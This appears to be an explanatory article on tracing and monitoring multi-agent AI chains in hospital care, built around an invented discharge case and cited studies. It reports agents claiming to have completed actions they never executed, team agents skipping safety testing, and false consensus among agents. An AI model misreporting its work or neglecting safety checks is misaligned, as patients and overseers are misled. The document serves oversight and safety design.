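# Decision-chain identifiers and outcome monitoring for multi-agent AI in safety-critical work

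## Chains of decisions in hospitals and other safety-critical work

Decision-chain identifiers and outcome monitoring are methods for following a piece of work through several AI systems and learning how it turned out for the person concerned. They are meant for safety-critical work, such as hospital care and the control of industrial plant or traffic, where a failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Each step in this work relies on what earlier steps produced. As AI systems take over some of the steps, an early mistake can pass through several of them before a person sees it, and the harm may come days after the last system has finished.

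An *agent* is an AI system that takes steps towards a goal, using tools or other agents, without a person directing each step. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter on governance for academic medical centres, draws the safety boundary between systems that suggest actions and systems that carry them out. An AI scribe that only drafts a note leaves the doctor to act, but when an agent sends a request for treatment approval to a patient's insurer, any error in it reaches the insurer's computers before anyone looks at it. The chapter treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the relevant safety variable.

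A *decision* is any output of an agent that another agent, a person or a system then acts on. This includes a summary of a patient's chart, because anyone who works from the summary alone cannot take into account what it omits. A *handoff* is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. A *decision chain* is all the decisions on one case and the links between them. It may branch and rejoin, as when one summary feeds two agents and one of them also reads the other's output.

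*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating agent systems, divides chains into pipelines, whose stages follow a set sequence, and networks, which choose their route as they go. In a pipeline, an error at an early stage passes undetected into the later ones, and the fixed order offers no way to recover from it. A network can take a different route each time it runs on the same starting case, which makes it hard even to define the correct run.

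### Where such chains run in 2026

Developers split work among agents because a single system performs worse when it has too many different jobs. Mount Sinai's *Orchestrated Multi-Agent AI Systems Outperforms Single Agents in Health Care* describes a test in which a central "orchestrator" divided tasks among specialised agents. These tasks included finding information, extracting data and calculating medication doses. The system stayed accurate under simulated loads of up to 80 tasks at once.

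One documented deployment is at Stanford, where specialists from several disciplines meet as a thoracic tumor board to discuss patients with chest cancers and need a short summary of each case. *Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*, by Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues, describes how the team began with a labour-intensive AI workflow, built several automated versions, compared these with summaries by physicians, and put the final version into routine use with monitoring after launch. The chain of decisions is short and ends with the doctors at the meeting.

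According to ICT&health's *NHS hospital explores the future of agentic AI* (2026), Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has started its 15-month AI agent programme further from patient care, with administrative work such as matching suppliers' statements to invoices. The agents run alongside the existing manual processes.

In the United States, electronic health record systems now come with agents. Epic, which sells these systems, has a tool that can query clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance. In October, Landi (2026) reported in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* that Epic's agents and its customers' custom agents can also perform tasks in other companies' applications. A chain of decisions can therefore leave the hospital's own systems partway through. The hospital may not have a full list of the agents involved.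 The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) mentions one health system that found roughly three times as many agents in its approved low-code tools as use cases that had cleared formal review.

Published designs go well beyond this. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) outlines a design for an emergency department in which one agent scores the patient's risk, another sequences imaging, laboratory work and bed assignment, another drafts the notes and discharge summary, and a billing agent checks that the notes support the codes. There is little evidence on clinical chains of that length. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a November review, found mostly technical validation studies, proofs of concept and conceptual frameworks, with relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. The count by Mirto and colleagues, which covers all fields, also suggests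 that real-world testing is limited, with 175 of 262 papers using simulated environments and 54 using real ones.

### The discharge chain D1 to D5

In this invented case, a patient is about to leave hospital on a blood thinner, which prevents clots but makes the patient bleed more easily. The kidneys clear many of these drugs from the body, so a patient with failing kidneys may need a smaller dose or a different drug. Five agents handle the discharge.

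| Decision | Agent | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Intake | The full chart | Summarises the chart and omits a recent kidney result |
| D2 | Dosing | The summary from D1 | Sets the dose of the blood thinner |
| D3 | Checking | The same summary, and the dose from D2 | Approves the dose |
| D4 | Discharge | The approval from D3 | Closes the stay |
| D5 | Scheduling | The discharge from D4 | Books follow-up in six weeks |

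The case now has the status "discharged, follow-up booked". This is its *terminal state*, the status a case is left in when the workflow has no further steps due. Thousands of uneventful discharges end in the same state. On day 9 after discharge, the patient returns to the hospital with a bleed. The bleed is part of the *outcome*, which is what happens to the person concerned, possibly long after the terminal state. All five agents finished more than a week ago, and the follow-up appointment, at which a doctor might have noticed the problem, is still more than four weeks away.

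In this example D5 does book the appointment, but a workflow can record a terminal state that is already false. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents that deal directly with patients, found that some reported completing actions they had never executed. This problem was concentrated in two of the weaker models. A patient may then believe that a prescription refill or an appointment is in place when it is not.

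### Why each agent can pass its own test

Suppose the hospital tests the five agents separately and finds each of them right 98% of the time. If their errors are independent of one another, the chance that all five decisions on a case are right is

$$0.98^5 \approx 0.904$$

or about 90%. Of 1,000 discharges, some 96 would contain an error somewhere. For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each agent would have to reach about 99.8%.

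The figure rests on the strong assumption that agents' errors are independent. A long, messy chart may cause several agents to err at once, which concentrates errors in fewer cases and raises the share of error-free chains. That share could reach at most 98%, if every error fell on the same patients. However, concentrated errors make checking much less effective, because an agent reviewing another's work is more likely to err on the same cases.

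Suppose that in each of the 20 discharges per 1,000 where D1 goes wrong, its summary leaves out a result that should have changed the dose. If a checking agent with access to the full chart caught nine in ten of the wrong doses, two would reach patients. A checking agent that read only D1's summary would miss all 20, because nothing in the summary contradicts the dose. A hurried person in D3's place, with the same summary on the screen, would miss them too. Yet the two checking agents could earn the same score if the hospital tested them on complete summaries.

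The arithmetic understates the problem in the invented case, because four of the five decisions would pass a stand-alone test. The dose and the approval were correct given the summary. D4 closed a stay whose paperwork was in order, and D5 booked an ordinary interval. Only D1 was wrong, and a test of the intake agent would reveal the error only if someone had listed the kidney result as something a good summary must include.

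In their survey, Mirto and colleagues call the general problem a "decomposition mismatch". Classical software testing supports claims about a whole system with component tests and integration tests over a bounded set of interactions. In agent systems, failures often arise in the coordination between planners, memory, tools, users and other agents, so the evidence must also cover complete runs. Mirto and colleagues still consider component tests necessary, and they are right, because an intake agent that omits results from one chart in five should never be put into a chain.

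The point holds outside medicine. In the same survey, vehicle safety monitors assess the predicted path instead of a single control output, because a collision depends on how the situation develops. Industrial models that perform well on historical data get worse when sensors shift or equipment degrades, and an agent that acts on such a model inherits the fault, much as D2 inherits the summary.

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a diagnostic agent that feeds a scheduling agent, which then triggers an agent that seeks the insurer's approval. Designers built each downstream agent to treat its input as authoritative, so it is likely to inherit errors from the agent before it. Researchers have begun running experiments to measure how often this happens.

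A further difficulty is that different organisations may control different parts of a chain, and typically none of them can observe the whole. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical company chatbot for mental health. An employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, an outside company's classifier flags a crisis, and a remark about a stressful day leads to a formal report. An audit of any one part would miss how the effects combined.

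One remedy is to test at several levels. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) proposes separate scores for the model, the agent and a simulated workflow, since a system can do well on the first two and still fail because of an incomplete handoff or an ignored update. Simulating the discharge chain with the kidney result included in the chart could expose the omission before any patient was at risk. But the paper explicitly makes no claim about patient safety or care outcomes, even for its workflow score, and such claims would require studies of real care.

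### Watching the parts and watching the ending

Monitoring of live systems divides in the same way. *Component monitoring* tracks whether each agent is running, how long it takes, what it costs and how good its individual outputs are. *End-to-end monitoring* tracks each case from the first decision to the patient's outcome.

Component monitoring can be thorough. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports on Hyperscribe, an agent that turns the audio of a medical visit into structured updates to the patient's chart. The team, partly from the software company Canvas Medical, tracked scores against marking criteria, feedback from clinicians in live use, technical performance, and cost. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 sets of criteria for 823 cases, and the median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. The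 median processing time was 8.1 seconds per audio segment, and automatic retries brought the completion rate in experiments to 99.6%. Over three months, the share of live feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%.

The paper's title includes "end-to-end", but none of its four measures is a patient outcome. That may be reasonable for a scribe whose notes a clinician reads. One clinician complained that the agent had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. The engineers learned of the error because someone who had been in the room read the note. In a longer chain, the next reader may be another agent with no memory of the conversation and no other source to check the note against.

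The hypothetical discharge looks fine on this kind of dashboard because all five agents responded, the cost was normal, the summary read well and the workflow finished. The hospital records the bleed on day 9 as a new admission, and nothing connects it to the summary that left out the kidney result.

End-to-end monitoring also has weaknesses. Outcomes arrive late, whereas an uptime check can reveal a stalled agent within minutes. Outcomes also have many causes. Some patients bleed on a correct dose, so a readmission is a reason to review the chain of decisions but doesn't prove that anything in it went wrong. That review requires a record of the chain. In July 2026 the working group at CHAI was still asking how agents should pass patient context consistently through a workflow, and what information would make their reasoning traceable.

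Three techniques deal with different parts of this problem. A *chain identifier* is a code attached to every decision on a case, so that the hospital can retrieve D1 to D5 together. If the hospital also records which decisions fed into which, it can see that D2 and D3 both drew on D1. An *alert* notifies a responsible person when a chain ends in an unexpected state or an unexpected outcome follows, such as a bleed nine days after a routine discharge. In a *chain review*, people meet on a schedule to compare chains that ended in harm with similar chains that did not.

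## How one agent's error becomes another agent's input

At any handoff, an agent can introduce an error, or it can pass on, repair or hide one it received. These events call for different remedies, but a record of only the final dose does not show which occurred.

In the discharge chain, D1 introduces the error by omitting the kidney result. D2 passes it on by choosing a dose that would suit the patient described in the summary, which turns a gap in the text into a number of milligrams that looks complete. D3 then hides the error by passing on the word "approved" without noting that the check covered only the summary, so D4 has less reason to open the chart than D2 had. D5 passes the error on with a routine follow-up date.

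No agent in this case repairs the error. D3 could repair it by opening the chart, finding the kidney result and sending the case back to D2. If D3 instead lowered the dose without telling anyone, the patient would get the right dose, but the later agents would still work from incomplete information and nobody would learn that the intake agent omits results.

The software between agents can introduce errors too. In early 2026, the developers of a clinical pipeline that sends care plans to a pharmacist kept a log of its failures on synthetic patients. In one entry, the agent assigned to challenge the clinical reasoning received "N/A" for a patient's social history, while the reasoning agent had the actual data. The code that prepared the challenger's copy of the record did not recognise the social history category, and the developers corrected it. In another entry, the reasoning agent answered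 a request for changes with a commentary on the request. This 6,080-character reply overwrote an approved plan of 67,000 characters, and every later agent processed it as if it were the plan. The developers added a fixed rule that rejects any revision less than half as long as the previous draft.

### An audit of 14,400 cases

A log like this shows that such failures occur, but gives little indication of how often. Zhu, Gu and colleagues counted them in teams of language-model agents that answer medical questions together (*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, 2025). In a typical team, several agents give opinions, often in roles such as radiologist or surgeon, and review one another's views. A coordinating agent then writes a joint answer, a step called synthesis. Many designs start another round if the agents still disagree.

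The MedAgentAudit method began with 3,600 logs from six team designs. A language model proposed labels for the failures in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged these labels into ten types. Two clinicians then examined 360 further logs and found no failure outside the ten types. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

In the second stage, a language model acting as an automated auditor judged each step of 14,400 new cases as they ran, without altering any step. There were 100 questions for each combination of the six designs, six question sets (three of text and three of medical images) and four models per set.

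| Stage | Failure | Share of audited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | States a fact or image finding that the case does not support | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Ignores or misreads a required input, such as the image | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Roles do not match the case | 22.71% |
| Discussion | A specialist agent gives only generic reasoning | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Agents repeat their initial views without re-examining the evidence | 98.42% |
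| Discussion | Incompatible claims stay unresolved | 9.33% |
| Joint answer | Follows an agent's role instead of checking the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Joint answer | Contradicts the team's own earlier answer | 18.53% |
| Joint answer | Overlooks contradictions between the supporting arguments | 5.48% |
| Joint answer | Drops a correct minority view | 5.11% |

Agents usually introduced unsupported observations at the first reading, and these often remained in the discussion. In one pathology case, an agent mistook the specimen label in the picture for a surgical clamp but still chose the right answer, so a test that scored only that answer would have missed the error. The agents then built on this imaginary surgical scene in their discussion and unanimously agreed on a wrong answer.

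Views were repeated in 98.42% of cases, which shows that an extra turn of discussion seldom amounts to a fresh look at the evidence. But repeating a view is harmless when the view is right, and repetition is too common to distinguish the good cases from the bad. The 5.11% figure for suppressed minority views probably understates the risk, because in many of the audited cases no minority held the right answer.

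Authority bias became more common in later rounds, affecting 35.30% of syntheses in the first round, 63.23% in the second and 68.75% in the third. In one case, two specialists reading a pelvic scan kept to the same answer, but the coordinating agent adopted the radiology agent's different answer because of that agent's role. Part of the rise is probably a selection effect, since easy cases tend to end in the first round and leave the disputed ones for later. MedAgents, a design that repeats rounds until its agents agree or reach a limit, showed the same pattern on its own, with the rate rising from 42.4% to 72.1%, but it too sends mainly disputed cases into later rounds.

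The reliability of these rates depends on the auditor's accuracy. Three medical experts reviewed 400 of its verdicts. Measured against their majority view, the auditor's average *sensitivity* (the share of real failures it flagged) was 0.965, and its average *specificity* (the share of sound steps it cleared) was 0.808. But the sample contained 20 flagged and 20 unflagged instances of every failure type, regardless of how rare the type was. Of the 200 flags, 48 were false alarms, and of the 200 all-clears, 6 were misses.

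Suppose those proportions hold for a failure that the auditor flags in 50 of 1,000 instances. About 38 of the flags would be correct, but the auditor would miss about 29 failures among the 950 instances it cleared. It would therefore catch only 38 of 67 real failures, or 57%. That percentage is uncertain because it is based on only six misses, but the rates for rare failures are still much less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

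The test cases were also far simpler than hospital work. They were multiple-choice questions, many from examinations and textbooks, with no new test results midway and no prescriptions or bookings to make. Zhu and colleagues warn that agents that use tools or work inside health record systems may fail in other ways. The discharge chain looks worse than these teams in one respect, because D2 and D3 never see the chart, whereas the agents that gave a first opinion in the tests had the original case.

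### False agreement

D2 and D3 both rely on D1's summary, but when D3 approves D2's dose, the hospital may still treat the agents' agreement as a second opinion. Decisions that rest on the same earlier decision have *shared ancestry*, and their agreement gives no protection against an error in that earlier decision.

Bayes' rule shows how much an approval is worth:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{approved}\mid\text{right})}$$

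In the earlier example, a checker with the full chart missed only one wrong dose in ten. If it also approves nearly all the right ones, the last fraction is about 0.1, and an approval cuts the odds of a wrong dose tenfold. A checker that reads only the summary approves wrong and right doses equally often, so the fraction is 1 and its approval leaves the odds unchanged. Approvals from three more checkers with the same summary would also leave the odds unchanged, but the record would show five agents in agreement.

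A shared origin is easy to miss because the agents can have different names, roles and wording. Zhu and colleagues describe how evidence weakens at handoffs, because a claim's origin is harder to see once it has moved from one agent's answer into another's input, and each reuse makes the claim look more plausible. They also found a case in which three specialist agents chose the same answer about a cancer while applying incompatible rules for staging the lymph nodes. The coordinating agent attributed the conflict to terminology.

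Giving agents separate access to the chart removes one shared cause of error, but two agents built on the same language model may still misread the same result in the same way. Zhu and colleagues used a single model for all the agents in each team, so their study cannot show how much a mixture of models would help.

A fixed rule can check a decision without depending on another agent's reading. The logged pipeline's developers found that when the reasoning agent's plans improved, the challenging agent had less to object to. Its agreement led the system to rate a high-risk patient green, even though the patient had badly outdated test results and was taking a drug whose helpful dose is close to its harmful one. The developers added a rule that reads the patient's record directly and sets a minimum warning level for such cases, whatever the agents conclude. In the discharge chain, a similar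 rule could look up the latest kidney result before any blood thinner left the hospital. It would protect only against dangers that someone had thought to list, and the pipeline's drug-specific rules covered only warfarin and digoxin.

### Why agents in a team check less

Even an agent with access to the evidence may not use it if checking looks like another agent's job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same task to a single agent and to a team of nine built on the same model. The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

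The team's manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

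The team's agents were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients and, when they did notice, to try to fix the problem. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on human bystanders. Controlling statistically for testing, discovery and attempted repair reduced the average gap across the five models from 24 points to about 4. Another language model labelled these behaviours, and it was given each run's result before labelling. That may have strengthened the link between the behaviours and the results, although the model had to support each label with a quotation from the log. In a second task, building a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained the gap for only one of the five models.

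People often want an agent to keep to its assigned task, since a scheduling agent that started changing doses would also be dangerous. The problem in the discharge chain is that five agents have narrow tasks and none is responsible for whether this patient can safely go home.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager did it. Instructions to look for safety problems did not change that.
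- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models, but was unreliable overall.
- Making every coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the work, often did.
- A written statement of the system's safety requirements helped modestly by itself. Together with a safety lead, it was the most reliable remedy. On the sepsis task it brought teams close to the upper end of the single agents' range.

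The failure of peer review is the most troubling of these results for a hospital, because a checking agent such as D3 is an obvious safeguard to add. A safety lead for the discharge chain would need both the authority to reopen D2's dose and access to the full chart. If it relied on D1's summary, as D3 did, it would miss the same error. The experiments all used Claude agents writing software, so they support this design only indirectly.

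### Teams that absorb errors

Adding agents does not always make a system worse. On the news recommender, where safety meant keeping misinformation out of the top 50 articles, the team using Mythos Preview scored only 3 points below the single agent. The same model had shown the largest gap on sepsis, so a result on one task is a poor guide to the next. In the medical question tests, some teams answered more accurately than a single agent using the same model, though many did worse where the model was already strong alone.

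A review step can also correct an error when the reviewer goes back to the evidence. In one case, agents discussed a trial of placing breathing tubes in a helicopter setting. A reviewing agent objected that the trial, with 30 attempts, might be too small to justify dismissing the two tubes that had gone into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe. It also asked whether the trial had looked at other ways the setting hampers care. Zhu and colleagues present this as a review that changed the discussion instead of adding to the usual repetition.

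The timing of an error also matters, as does how much of an agent's thinking reaches the next one. *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions* (Liu, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) simulated a doctor agent that questioned a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for five. The study inserted hints, standing in for human advice, at the turn where the doctor agent's diagnosis had shifted most. In the main comparison, correct hints with reasons raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, and wrong hints lowered it only to 48%.

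The damage was greater in a smaller test of 25 cases that had such an unstable turn in both conversations. Without hints, the doctor agent diagnosed 15 correctly. A wrong hint during the patient conversation cut this to 8, and the chance to consult a specialist afterwards did not undo the harm. With correct hints in both conversations, the agent diagnosed 19 correctly.

The doctor agent still had the right diagnosis among its top three in 16 of the 25 cases after the wrong hint, compared with 17 without any hint. An agent that passes on all three possibilities, rather than only the first, gives the next agent alternatives it can use to correct the error. The samples are small and the model, GPT-4.1, is old, so the exact numbers matter less than the finding that the wrong hint affected the first choice more than the list.

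### What clinical guidance measures

Hospitals that want to count these events have few agreed measures. CHAI's *Agentic AI — Unified T&E Framework* arranges evaluation metrics in a grid of six kinds of agent activity and six kinds of risk. The column for context and handoffs contains no metrics, and the grid marks 32 gaps overall. The gaps include the rate at which errors spread along a chain of tools, how faithfully context survives handoffs between agents, and how often a coordination failure can be traced to its source. Researchers have begun to automate this tracing. A later version of the grid covers ten kinds of risk, including patient safety and delegated authority, but it still marks gaps in coverage and lists error propagation as a concern between agents.

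CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a metric for the share of required facts that a summary covers, and D1 fails this test. But the supporting benchmark consists of 500 medical paper abstracts and has no pass mark for patient charts. Another metric is the share of sessions with a complete trace from intake to terminal state, and a third is the share of planned milestones that a team of agents reaches. The discharge chain could score 100% on both while the kidney result was missing.

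Under CHAI's accompanying guide, developers should mark which data points an agent added or changed, and have an identified person vouch for the agent's output before it enters the health record. These marks would expose an invented result but not D1's error, which is an omission. A person who saw only the summary could vouch for it in good faith.

Such guidance has little real-world outcome data behind it, as CHAI's *Methodology for T&E Framework Development* acknowledges. Ardic found the same gap in research on clinical agents. Professional bodies are writing rules anyway. The American Medical Association released its own governance framework in October, and *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) describes it as one of several efforts by industry groups in the absence of federal regulation.

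A hospital could fill part of the gap by planting errors. It might start with 100 test charts in which a kidney result should change the dose, and count how often D1 omits the result from its summary. It would then delete the result from all 100 summaries and follow each case through the chain. The propagation rate would be the share of wrong doses that reached D4, and the repair rate would be the share that D3 sent back for correction. The hospital could also check the approvals to see how often D4 was warned that kidney function was unknown. Because D3 sees only the summary, the hospital should expect few repairs, if any. It could then give D3 access to the chart and run the same 100 cases again.

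## Chain identifiers: what is recorded and how it is passed on

To follow a planted error from D1 to D4, the hospital has to retrieve every decision on the case and see what each agent received. It needs the same information on day 9, when someone treating the bleed asks where the dose came from. Tracing these decisions starts with the chain identifier. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) count monitoring and traceability as part of an agent system's design, along with how the agents connect and what each may do.

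Hospitals and their software already use several other kinds of code, but each groups decisions differently:

- A patient identifier covers everything that has happened to the patient, including a knee operation ten years ago.
- An agent identifier picks out the dosing agent, which may set hundreds of doses a day.
- A session identifier covers one continuous exchange with an agent, and D1's session may close before D2's opens.
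- A request identifier pairs a single call with its reply. D2 might make a dozen calls to set one dose.

The hospital creates the chain identifier when the case opens, and every agent copies it unchanged. In the discharge chain, the case might open when a doctor marks the patient as ready to leave.

### The decision record

The identifier is one field in a record that the software writes for each decision. A minimal record has nine fields.

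| Field | Content | What a reviewer can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The chain identifier | Every decision on the case |
| Decision | A code unique to this decision | This decision, apart from others by the same agent |
| Parents | Codes of the earlier decisions it received | The path back through the chain |
| Agent and version | The agent, with the versions of its model and instructions | Other cases that the same version handled |
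| Inputs | References to the exact documents it read | Whether the agent had the kidney result |
| Output | The decision, or a reference to it | What the next agent received |
| Time | When the agent started and finished | Whether a test result had arrived by then |
| Authority | The permission or protocol it acted under | Whether the agent was allowed to do this |
| Human approval | Who approved it and what they saw, or "none" | Whether a person had a chance to catch the error |

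Each input needs a reference to a fixed version. A reference to "the chart" is of little use on day 9, since the chart by then includes the bleed. A reference to version 212 lets the reviewer open the chart as it was when D1 was made, and avoids copying the patient's history into every record. The parents field lists only decisions, but the inputs field also lists documents that no agent produced, so D1 has an input but no parent.

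In the invented case, all five records have the chain identifier C-2081 and "none" under human approval. The other fields look like this:

| Decision | Parents | Agent, version | Inputs | Output | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | None | Intake 3.2 | Chart, version 212 | Summary | 09:02 | May read charts |
| D2 | D1 | Dosing 1.8 | Summary | Dose | 09:04 | Blood-thinner protocol |
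| D3 | D1, D2 | Checking 2.0 | Summary, dose | Approval | 09:05 | May approve doses |
| D4 | D3 | Discharge 4.1 | Approval | Stay closed | 11:30 | May close stays |
| D5 | D4 | Scheduling 1.1 | Discharge | Follow-up in six weeks | 11:31 | May book clinics |

The chart appears only once, as an input to D1, so a reviewer can quickly see that no later agent opened it. The reviewer still has to compare the chart with the summary to learn that the summary left out the kidney result. The table shows what D3 received, which may differ from what influenced D3. The table is also only as reliable as the hospital's protection against forged or altered entries.

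### How an identifier travels between programs

Software engineers faced a version of this problem on large websites, where one click can set off calls between dozens of programs. They call the record of all those calls a *trace* and the record of each operation within it a *span*. Each span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that called it.

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the body that sets many of the web's technical rules, defines how programs pass these codes on. The sender adds a header, a short line of text that accompanies a request. The header's name is `traceparent`, and one of the standard's examples has this value:

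`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

| Field | Length in characters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 | The version of the format, currently 00 |
| Trace-id | 32 | The code of the whole trace |
| Parent-id | 16 | The code of the operation that sent the request |
| Trace-flags | 2 | Settings, of which this version defines one: whether the sender may have recorded the trace |

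With its three hyphens, the value is 55 characters long. Suppose that D1's program calls D2's, which then calls D3's:

1. D1's program receives no header, so it generates a random trace-id and a code for its own operation, `b7ad6b7169203331`.
2. It sends the summary to D2's program with the header above.
3. D2's program keeps the trace-id, notes `b7ad6b7169203331` as its parent and generates its own code, `00f067aa0ba902b7`.
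4. When it sends the dose to D3's program, the header has the same trace-id, but D2's code now stands where D1's did.
5. Each program separately sends its span to a central store, which assembles the trace from the shared trace-id and the parent codes.

No central office has to issue the codes. Each character of the trace-id stands for four bits, which makes 128 in all. If programs generate *n* trace-ids at random, the chance that any two coincide is roughly

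$$\frac{n^2}{2\times 2^{128}}$$

For a billion traces, that is about 1.5 in 10²¹.

A second header, `tracestate`, holds up to 32 entries in formats that tracing companies define. W3C forbids personal or otherwise sensitive information in either header, so a hospital must not build its codes from patient numbers.

Many programs create spans and headers with software from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that also publishes standard names for the data in a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes names for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation it belongs to and the data source it used. Together with the span's times, these cover a good part of the decision record. But the field for the messages an agent received is opt-in, so by default a trace of the discharge would record that D2 ran for some seconds without an error, but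 not the summary it worked from. The conventions also list no fields for authority or human approval, so a hospital would have to add its own.

It is safer to give the chain identifier its own field in the message, with the trace-id recorded beside it, than to use the trace-id as the chain identifier. Any program along the way may start a new trace, and the discharge chain pauses for more than two hours between D3 and D4. A field in the message also survives the loss of a header.

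### When a decision has several parents

The `traceparent` header has room for one parent-id, so the spans under a single trace ID form a tree, as http.dev describes. But D3 received both the summary from D1 and the dose from D2. If D2's program calls D3's, the tree shows D2 as D3's only parent and omits the direct link from D3 to the summary.

A reviewer of this case could still reach D1 through D2. But if another agent had checked the patient's other medicines for interactions and sent its result to D3, the tree would contain no path from D3 back to that agent, even though a mistake by that agent could also have led to the bleed.

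A deeper problem with call trees is that a span's parent is its caller, which may have contributed no information. If an orchestrator like the one in the Mount Sinai test called all five discharge agents, it would be the parent of all five spans, and the tree would not connect the dose to the summary it was based on.

One remedy is OpenTelemetry's *span links*. Besides its one parent, a span can link to any number of other spans, in the same trace or a different one, with a note on each link. D3's span could link to D1 with the note "summary" and to D2 with the note "dose". The other remedy is the list in the decision record's parents field. The list does not depend on any tracing product, while span links show the connections in tools that engineers already use. A hospital can keep the list as its main record and generate the links from it.

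The software that delivers an agent's inputs should fill in the list. Asking the agent to name its own sources is riskier, because some agents in tests with patients reported actions they had never taken.

Each revision also needs a new decision code. In the clinical pipeline where, according to the log, a commentary overwrote an approved plan, separate codes would have kept both texts retrievable. New codes ensure that every parent link runs from a later decision to an earlier one, so no decision can be its own ancestor. The decisions and their links then form a *directed acyclic graph*.

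### Walking back from the ending

A short algorithm finds every decision that contributed to an ending. It keeps a list of decisions still to visit and a set of ancestors already found.

```
ancestors(ending):
    found = empty set
    missing = empty set
    to_visit = [ending]
    while to_visit is not empty:
        d = take the first item from to_visit
        for each p in parents(d):
            if p has no record:
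                add p to missing
            else if p is not in found:
                add p to found
                add p to the end of to_visit
    return found, missing
```

Starting from D5, the walk goes as follows:

| Decision visited | Its parents | Ancestors found so far | Still to visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| D5 | D4 | D4 | D4 |
| D4 | D3 | D4, D3 | D3 |
| D3 | D1, D2 | D4, D3, D1, D2 | D1, D2 |
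| D1 | None | D4, D3, D1, D2 | D2 |
| D2 | D1, already found | D4, D3, D1, D2 | None |

The walk visits each decision once, follows each of the five links once, and returns D1 to D4 with no missing records. In a longer chain that split in two and rejoined twenty times, a walk that didn't check for decisions already found would follow all 2²⁰ routes from end to start, which is more than a million.

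A branching chain can have several endings, which are the decisions not recorded as the parent of any other decision. The reviewer then walks the chain from each one.

The chain identifier is useful even when records have parent links, because each can be used to check the other. If D4's record lost its parent link, the walk from D5 would stop at D4, but a search for C-2081 would still return all five decisions. Software can compare the two results for every case and flag any difference as a probable break.

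The links can also be followed forwards. If a review found that version 3.2 of the intake agent omits kidney results, the hospital could find every summary that version produced, follow the links to the doses based on them, and contact the patients who have not yet bled.

### What the standards for agents include

OpenTelemetry's conventions for naming agent data are still provisional. The project formed a generative AI group in April 2024 to trace calls to language models, and the group later expanded to cover agents and tools (Greptime, 2026). In June 2026 the project deprecated the conventions in its main repository and moved them to a separate one, according to Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*. OpenTelemetry's old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move. On 21 August the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development"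 and had no official release (TrueFoundry, 2026).

Field names may change while a hospital still needs its old records. OpenTelemetry asked makers of existing software not to switch to newer conventions by default, so agents from two vendors may send the same fact under different names. The hospital can convert all records to its own format and note which version of the conventions each one came from.

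Two protocols govern much of the traffic. One is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 for messages between agents. In the versions published that year, a message can include a task identifier, a context identifier that groups related tasks, and a list of other tasks it refers to. The context identifier resembles a chain identifier, and the list of tasks resembles a list of parents. However, the list is optional, and the receiving agent's server normally creates the context identifier, so a case that passes through five vendors' agents may end up with several context identifiers.

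The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Each request has an identifier that matches it to its reply, and an open metadata field that can hold the `traceparent` value. Neither protocol requires the sender to state an agent's version, its authority or who approved the decision. A hospital that wants those facts at every handoff has to specify them in its contracts.

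### Where chains break

Even a well-designed identifier gets lost when information travels by a route the designers did not cover. The simplest case is a person retyping a result from one system into another. If a pharmacist retypes D2's dose into the pharmacy system, the new record has no link to D2.

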